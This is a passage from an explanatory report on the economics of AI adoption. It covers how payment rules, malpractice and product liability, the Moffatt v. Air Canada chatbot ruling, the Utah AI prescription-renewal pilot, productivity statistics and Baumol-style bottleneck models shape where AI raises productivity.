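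A provider paid by the hour can lose money by saving time. Many state Medicaid programmes, which cover people with low incomes, pay home-care agencies in 15-minute units. In the earlier example, an AI-written note shortened a carer's visit from 45 minutes to 40, which saves 15 minutes over three visits. If the agency receives $6 for that time and pays the carer $4.50, it loses $1.50 plus the price of the software. The agency gains only if it can fill the saved time with other visits.

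Hospitals, by contrast, often gain from saving labor. Medicare pays most of them a fixed sum for each admission, based mainly on the diagnosis, so a hospital that treats the same patient with fewer hours of labor keeps the savings. AI scribes suit the existing payment system even better, because they reduce paperwork and can also lead to higher bills. How widely a tool spreads may therefore depend as much on how insurers pay as on how well it works.

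### What one injury claim does to the savings

When AI contributes to an injury, the patient may sue the clinician or hospital for malpractice, the maker for a defective product, or both. Malpractice usually depends on whether the clinician met the standard of care, meaning the care a competent colleague would have given. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) pointed out that this standard discourages doctors from following unusual AI advice. A doctor who follows it and harms a patient may be liable, while one who ignores good advice and gives the standard treatment is usually not. The incentive would reverse if using AI became part of the standard of care.

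The RISE Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would confirm that doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI must verify its output, according to PYMNTS. AI developers would have to publish specifications of their models so that professionals could judge when to rely on them. This would clarify who is responsible, but professionals would still have to spend time checking the output.

A simple invented example shows how much a rare injury can matter. A nursing home is considering a robot that saves five minutes of a carer's time per lift. At $24 an hour, that is worth $2. The robot fails once in every 1,000 lifts, and one failure in 100 injures a resident badly enough to lead to a $400,000 claim. The home can expect one claim per 100,000 lifts, so

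expected gain per lift = labour saved − (chance of a claim × cost of a claim) = $2 − $4 = −$2.

Even before paying for the robot, the home loses money, although 99,999 out of 100,000 lifts lead to no claim. The robot would have to fail no more than once in 2,000 lifts just to cover the claims.

This calculation leaves out the injuries that carers cause. If lifting by hand leads to a similar claim once in 80,000 lifts, the home already pays an average of $5 per lift in claims. The robot would reduce that to $4 and save $2 of labour, so the home would gain $3 per lift. A manager who counts only the injuries caused by the robot would reject it, even though it is cheaper and safer than lifting by hand.

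Insurance also affects the decision. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Suppose the home's insurer covers injuries caused by carers but not by the robot. With 50,000 lifts a year, the home saves $100,000 in labour but has about a 39% chance of having to pay at least one $400,000 claim itself. A large chain could absorb that cost, but a small home might have to close.

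### Why most software escapes, and some does not

Anyone may write and sell ordinary software without a license. The national council that prepares American engineering exams introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because hardly anyone took it. Software contracts also commonly rule out payment for lost profits and cap other damages at what the customer paid over the previous year.

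Contract terms that limit liability help software firms more than care providers. Under section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most American sales law, it is presumed unfair for a seller of consumer goods to limit its liability for the consequences of a physical injury, but there is no such presumption for commercial losses. If a bug deletes a week of a plumbing company's bookings, the contract may limit the company's claim to a few hundred dollars, and the software firm can often restore the bookings from a backup. A contract is much less likely to protect a company whose product scalds someone.

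*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that companies can be liable for what their AI tells customers. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly indicated that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline refused to refund the difference and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

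The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows why liability rarely stops a company from automating customer service. If a chatbot saves C$5 per conversation, the savings from 130 conversations cover a mistake of that size. The nursing home's robot would have to perform 200,000 lifts to save enough to cover one claim. But a chatbot that gave the same wrong answer to thousands of customers would cost the company more.

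European law is about to make software companies liable for more of the harm they cause. By 9 December 2026, EU countries must bring their laws into line with a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from that date. Manufacturers must compensate people harmed by defective products even if they were not at fault, and software and AI count as products, according to Inside Privacy. The harm can be psychological. The law firm Reed Smith says companies cannot use contracts to exclude this liability, and that failing to provide security updates can make a product defective. In June, only about a third of EU countries had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

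The directive matters most for software that can hurt people, including the software in robots, and less for ordinary business software. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses or for damage to property used solely for work. A person burned by a boiler because its control software failed could claim compensation from the maker, but a plumbing company that lost its bookings could not. The directive also exempts free software developed outside any commercial activity.

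American politicians have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, published in December 2026, would make developers of the most advanced models liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A contract normally binds only those who sign it, so a developer could not rely on its customer agreements if its agent damaged an outsider's computers. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

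A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would stop developers from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability for harm caused by AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The bill is not law, so it cannot explain current AI use. If Congress passed it, AI companies would also bear some of the legal risk that now falls mainly on providers of physical services.

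Some software faces rules as strict as those in medicine. Aviation authorities judge flight software mainly by the standard DO-178C. The developer must meet 71 objectives if a failure could cause a crash, compared with 26 if it would have only a minor effect. Each requirement must be traced through the code to a test, and someone other than the author must do some of the checks. If writing code is only a small part of such a project, as in the earlier chip-design example, writing it faster barely shortens the project. AI could also help with tests and documents, but someone has to verify its output or show that the tool is reliable enough.

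A company that sells medical software may need new FDA clearance when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can ask the FDA to approve a plan for certain future changes in advance, but it cannot rewrite a diagnostic program every day, as a maker of booking software can. Physical work does not explain this difference, since developers at both companies work on screens. But regulation may be only part of the reason. An aircraft manufacturer would test flight software thoroughly even without a regulator, because a crash could ruin the company.

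### The same software under different laws

Researchers can best separate the effects of law from those of technology by comparing places that regulate the same tool differently. Therapy apps are a small example. After Illinois banned AI therapy, the Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some app companies had blocked access in states with such laws. The apps worked equally well in every state, so companies withdrew them only because of the law. General-purpose chatbots remained available, so some people may have switched to those, and the overall effect on AI use could be small.

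Utah has relaxed its rules on prescription renewals, which Anthropic gave as an example of work that a language model could speed up but that Anthropic had not seen Claude doing. In January 2026 Utah became the first state to let an AI system take part legally in renewal decisions, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system, made by Doctronic, can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors review its work for the first 250 patients. It can grant renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for medicines that a clinician has already prescribed.

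In the first five months of the Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For every 100 requests, the doctors therefore accepted about 66 of the AI's renewals and disagreed with six or seven. Two doctors may also disagree about a renewal, and the results do not show how often, so the disagreements were not necessarily dangerous mistakes. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the recommendations, but the state has started an independent review.

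The pilot shows that law was at least one obstacle, since the AI began doing this work once the state allowed it. It does not yet show that the AI saves doctors time, because they still reviewed its work in this phase. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the FDA had authorised no device based on a language model by September. A better test would follow similar clinics in Utah and a neighbouring state, and measure patients' waiting times, doctors' hours per renewal, and the number of patients harmed.

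Older technologies provide stronger evidence of how much the law can slow adoption. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Miller and Tucker (2009) compared American hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records as state privacy laws changed. They estimated that laws restricting the sharing of patient information reduced adoption by about a quarter, mainly because electronic records are less useful to a hospital that can't exchange them with others. Electronic records are office technology, so the hospitals' physical work could not explain the difference.

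Liability can encourage new technology as well as discourage it. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited how much patients could recover from healthcare providers, probably because doctors and hospitals at less risk of lawsuits had less need for devices that made treatment safer. By the same logic, a nursing home that pays for its carers' lifting injuries has more reason to buy a robot that prevents them. The study measured patents, however, so it does not show how liability affected the spread of existing devices.

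### Safety or protection from competition?

Patients often cannot judge whether a treatment is safe, and a mistake may be irreversible. Rules that require product testing and hold someone responsible can therefore make people more willing to use AI. A hospital has more reason to trust software that reads mammograms if the FDA has examined it than if only the seller has tested it. Healthcare businesses also report slightly above-average AI use despite these rules, so regulation has not kept AI out of the sector, though it may have limited what AI does there.

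The same rules can protect professionals from competition. When Illinois restricted AI therapy, the state branch of the National Association of Social Workers called the law "a win for both public protection and professional integrity", according to the state's licensing department (IDFPR 2025). The association's members would lose work if chatbots replaced them. The law also exempts peer support and religious counselling, so an untrained volunteer may still comfort someone in distress but may not provide therapy. Someone who cannot afford a therapist may end up with no help at all, and no regulator has to investigate that harm.

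Restricting who may do medical work can raise its price. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared American states with different rules on what nurse practitioners, who have more training than ordinary nurses but are not doctors, could do without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, and doctors earned more. The study found no sign that the rules affected infant deaths or malpractice premiums. But nurse practitioners are trained people with their own licences, so the result does not show that removing similar limits on AI would be equally safe.

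*Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah say the state's prescription pilot took them by surprise. They have a professional interest in who may prescribe, but they also know how renewals go wrong. For example, a patient's kidneys may have deteriorated since the last blood test, making the usual dose dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot, considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing health record. It compared the information available to the AI with what American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. If doctors often renew without the full record, requiring it only of the AI might prevent some mistakes, but it would also exclude patients whose records the system cannot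 reach. Some of them may run out of medicine while they wait for an appointment.

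## Whether the gains show in productivity statistics

If AI saves developers a lot of time and plumbers very little, output per hour should eventually grow faster in software than in plumbing. National statistics are a useful check on the trials because they cover whole sectors, including whatever companies lose to checking, waiting and rework. But they are published late and are least reliable for some of the sectors in this comparison.

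### How statisticians measure a sector's output

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. To calculate the national figure, statisticians divide an index of real output by an index of the hours of all workers, including owners and unpaid family members. Real output excludes price changes, so if a plumbing company's sales rise by 5% and plumbing prices rise by 3%, its real output has grown by about 2%.

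A company can also raise output per hour by buying more equipment. To allow for this, statisticians calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of growth in labour, capital and purchased inputs. If a software company's output grows by 10% with the same staff, and extra computers account for 4 percentage points of that, its TFP has grown by 6%. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes any errors in the other figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics captures AI use only implicitly, through the software that firms use in production, according to its *Productivity and Super Intelligence*.

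Firms may get AI free or bundled with other products, as Highfill and Samuels point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). A plumber who writes quotes with a free chatbot adds nothing to measured spending on AI. If a software company adds a good assistant to its booking program and charges the same price, its measured real output rises only if statisticians adjust for the improvement. Many developers write software for their own employer's use, and statisticians value that software by what it cost to produce. If AI halves the cost of a bank's new program, the bank can appear to have produced less software.

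Healthcare output is harder still to measure, because patients pay for treatments but want better health. In the Swedish screening trial, AI helped radiologists find more cancers, but a count of mammograms would miss that gain. The statistics may also overstate output when a fuller AI-written note moves a visit to a higher-paying billing code, because they may record more complex care even though the patient received the same treatment.

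Some productivity figures for physical work were puzzling long before AI. In the accounts that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles with BLS (BEA 2026), construction reduced national TFP growth by about 0.06 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2024. Economists disagree about whether builders' methods got worse, regulation slowed builders down, or the measurements are wrong. A small gain from AI would be hard to detect in these figures.

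### A pickup in national productivity

US labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A single revision had raised that figure from a first estimate of 3.6%. Quarterly growth also varies a lot, and was only 0.8% in the first quarter.

Longer periods are more informative. Productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, although manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%. Since the end of 2019, overall productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, which is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but only slightly above the 2.2% average since 1947.

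Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, thinks AI has probably contributed to the pickup but is unlikely to be the only cause. In a May speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026), he points to firms' heavy investment in many kinds of automation as their costs rose after the pandemic. His staff put the chance that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth at 25% in the first quarter, an estimate they made before the strong third quarter.

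Spending on AI also raises GDP, whether or not anyone gains from using it, so the growth from building a data centre is weak evidence that developers or plumbers get more done. In the third quarter, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, as Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. But much of the AI spending went on imports, so its net contribution to GDP was more modest, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

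### Which sectors sped up

The three US sectors most exposed to AI are information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. Davis's analysis for the Dallas Fed, *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, reports that their labour productivity has grown by 3.7% a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7% in the rest of the economy. These sectors account for 16% of hours worked but 40% of the country's productivity gains.

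Exposure doesn't measure actual use, so Davis also compared countries by how much they used Claude. At the end of 2025, Americans used Claude 3.69 times as much per working-age person as the world average, and people in the EU used it 1.85 times as much. In the EU as a whole, exposed sectors had not grown faster than others. But the link between exposure and growth was stronger in European countries that used Claude more, and the United States fitted the same pattern.

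This pattern is better evidence than the American figures alone, because something that boosted finance and software everywhere would not produce it. It is still a correlation. Countries that use Claude heavily may also have larger technology companies or more investment, and other AI products may be more popular elsewhere.

AI-using industries can grow faster without causing most of the national pickup. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a Kansas City Fed paper by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), compares industries' contributions to productivity growth in the 2010s with those from late 2022 to mid-2025. Total growth roughly doubled, from 1.2% to 2.5% a year, but a few industries produced most of it. When the researchers ranked industries from smallest contribution to largest, the first 64% of the economy added nothing on balance.

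They then compared these figures with AI use in the Census Bureau's business survey. Industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 percentage points a year faster. AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but only 3% of the variation in how much their contributions had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturers reported less AI use than information firms, but manufacturing's contribution rose by more. Retail was among the four largest contributors both before and after 2022, although retailers are not heavy users of AI.

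### Did AI make the difference?

In a study of 61 industries, Highfill and Samuels tried to allow for earlier trends. They called an industry AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for AI use in 2022, then compared growth before and after AI became widely known. If growth had sped up more in AI-intensive industries than in the others, the difference might be due to AI.

| Average growth per year | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–23 | Estimated effect |
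|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.75% | 2.01% | 0.47% | −0.41% | 2.1 points |
| Labour productivity | 2.91% | 2.99% | 1.24% | 0.02% | 1.3 points |

The table shows that the large estimated effects come partly from a slump in the other industries. Labour productivity in the AI-intensive industries barely accelerated. Almost all of the 1.3 points arose because growth in the other industries fell to zero, which could have happened for many reasons in the two years after the pandemic.

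The result also depends on which industries are counted as AI-intensive. When Highfill and Samuels grouped industries by their AI use in 2018, the estimates fell to 0.9 points for TFP and 0.55 for labour productivity, and neither was statistically significant. The only change to the AI-intensive group was that finance and insurance replaced education. The timing also makes the result doubtful, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and only 5.2% of companies used AI to produce goods or services that year. Such limited use could hardly have raised a whole industry's TFP growth by two points.

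### Using AI, selling it, or growing as before

Part of the information sector's growth comes from selling AI and the computing it runs on. If a cloud company rents more computing power to AI developers without adding staff, its productivity rises even if its own employees never use a chatbot. Highfill and Samuels did not separate producers of AI from users, because many companies are both. Çakır Melek and Miller found that contributions within the information sector had shifted towards publishing, which includes software, and towards data processing and hosting, which includes cloud services.

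According to Highfill and Samuels, economists eventually agreed that making information technology had been the main source of TFP growth in the computer boom of the 1990s, and found little evidence of wider spillovers from using it. AI could follow the same course, with fast TFP growth at the companies that sell it and little at plumbing companies that buy it.

Earlier trends explain some of the growth too. The information sector contributed 0.12 percentage points a year to national TFP growth from 1997 to 2021 and 0.11 points from 2021 to 2024, according to BEA, so its contribution was about as large before generative AI. Nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries beat the national average in the later period, but one of the 11 is real estate, whose output includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

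*AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth*, by Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas, used data on 59 industries from 2021 to 2024 and found that labour productivity grew markedly faster in industries more exposed to AI. The link with total factor productivity (TFP) was also positive but not statistically significant. Exposed industries had become more capital-intensive, which may explain the difference, since their workers may have produced more partly because they had more computers and software.

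The industry TFP accounts end in 2024, before coding agents became common, so they exclude any effect the agents have had since. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing software firms that use AI heavily but do not sell it with similar firms that use it little.

### What finance chiefs report

Executives can estimate AI's effect on productivity, which official statistics cannot isolate. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, they said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025.

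The survey also asked how AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment. If AI raises revenue by 1% and reduces jobs by 0.5%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is about 1.5%. Calculated this way, the average gain in 2025 was 0.6%, a third of what executives reported directly. The median firm had no gain on either measure, which fits the four-country survey, where most executives saw no effect.

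Finance had the largest implied gain, about 0.8%. The implied gain in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services was roughly 0.4%. For 2026, executives' forecasts imply a gain of 1.8% on average and more than 2% in finance and high-skill services. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that better work takes time to bring in revenue, since the gains reported for 2025 are about the same size as those implied for 2026. The 2026 figures are forecasts, though, and the executives may have overestimated the benefit.

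These categories don't allow a direct comparison between software and physical services, because "high-skill services" combines information with healthcare and education, and construction is grouped with manufacturing. The result shows that gains are larger where more workers have degrees, but it doesn't show whether a hospital gains less than a software company.

### Why the slow sector can dominate

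If AI makes digital work far more productive, the effect on the whole economy depends on how much people still want the things that AI cannot speed up. The economist William Baumol described this problem in 1967. When one sector becomes more productive and its prices fall, workers tend to move to sectors whose products people want along with the cheaper ones, and productivity in those sectors may be growing more slowly.

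A hypothetical country has 100 workers, who always consume digital services and hands-on care in equal amounts. Each worker can produce one unit of either, so 50 people work in each sector and the country produces 50 units of each service. AI then triples what a digital worker can produce but doesn't change what a care worker can produce. Now 25 people can supply 75 digital units, and the other 75 people supply 75 units of care. Output rises by 50%, and care grows from half of all jobs to three-quarters.

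| Digital output per worker | Pairs produced | Share of jobs in care | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | |
| 3 | 75 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 90 | 90% | 20% |
| 27 | 96 | 96% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100% | 4% |

If half of an economy's work is digital, even unlimited productivity in that half would only double output. This applies the speed-up formula for one person's week to a whole economy.

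Care also becomes more expensive relative to digital output. A digital worker now makes three units in the time a carer takes to provide one, but employers have to pay carers about as much as digital workers to keep them from leaving. A unit of care therefore costs about three times as much as a digital unit. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, although the people in the example can afford more of both.

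### How far people will switch

The example assumes that people use equal amounts of digital services and care, however cheap digital services become. The elasticity of substitution measures how willing people are to switch between the two when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 0.3, a 10% fall in the relative price of digital services raises the amount people use, relative to care, by about 3%. The next table repeats the example for several elasticities, with workers still free to change sector.

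| Elasticity | Rise in output when digital productivity triples | Share of jobs in care afterwards | Output with unlimited digital productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 56% | 68% | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 61% | 63% | 4 times |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | No limit |

The elasticity makes only a moderate difference for a tripling but a very large one for the ceiling, which is why people who expect very capable AI argue about it so much. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give such bottlenecks.

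Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Estimates of the elasticity between machines and workers mostly range from 0.3 to 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because those estimates include firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also note that computers' share of national income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If the elasticity were above 1, falling computer prices should have raised that share.

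They then ask what would happen if software's present tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Here s is software's share of GDP, about 2%, and σ is the elasticity. GDP would rise by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by 0.9% if it is 0.3. The formula leaves out any gain from people moving to other work. It would give no gain for the country of 100 workers with σ at 0, since 50 carers can supply only 50 units of care.

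It also leaves out software taking over tasks that people do now, which may be the larger effect. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the US economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth since 1950 if the set of automated tasks had stayed fixed. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic", so the 87% is rough.

One of critics' two main replies to the weak-link argument is that people may buy more digital goods as these get cheaper, perhaps in place of physical services, such as by watching an exercise class at home instead of paying a trainer. In the app marketplaces, however, cheaper coding did not raise total use. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the other main reply, that bottleneck arguments may need a lower elasticity than researchers usually find, and that output could still rise enormously before reaching a bottleneck.

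The other reply is that AI may speed up robotics and so raise productivity growth in the slow sector. In the example, once digital productivity has tripled, making carers 20% more productive raises output by another 14%, compared with 20% from tripling digital productivity a second time. A modest improvement in physical work such as lifting or plumbing can therefore raise output a lot once digital work is cheap. These improvements would come slowly if robot prices kept falling at the present 3% a year, but AI could make them fall faster.

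### Forecasts for the whole economy

In 2024 Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel replied the same year, using his method but questioning some of his numbers. Baslandze and colleagues report the resulting range as 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti cite a figure of 0.7. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and estimated a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

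Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low. St. Louis Fed researchers estimated that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, according to Fortune (2026). In the survey of finance chiefs, the implied TFP gain was 0.5% in 2025 alone, with another 1.5% expected in 2026. Neither comparison is exact, because the St. Louis estimate does not measure TFP and the survey measures revenue, so a firm that uses AI to win customers from a rival reports a gain even if the economy as a whole has none. But Acemoglu made the forecast before agents could complete a day's programming, and even modest gains would exceed its ten-year total.

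Weak-link models give a wider range because they allow AI to speed up research as well as production. In an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), bottlenecks could hold growth back, but growth could explode if AI automated every task in research and production. Jones and Tonetti use past data to simulate how long this might take. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that the large gains will come only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

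The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation sooner than Jones does. National statistics will not settle such disagreements soon. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth over the next 75 years is practically the same whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep some tasks, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.
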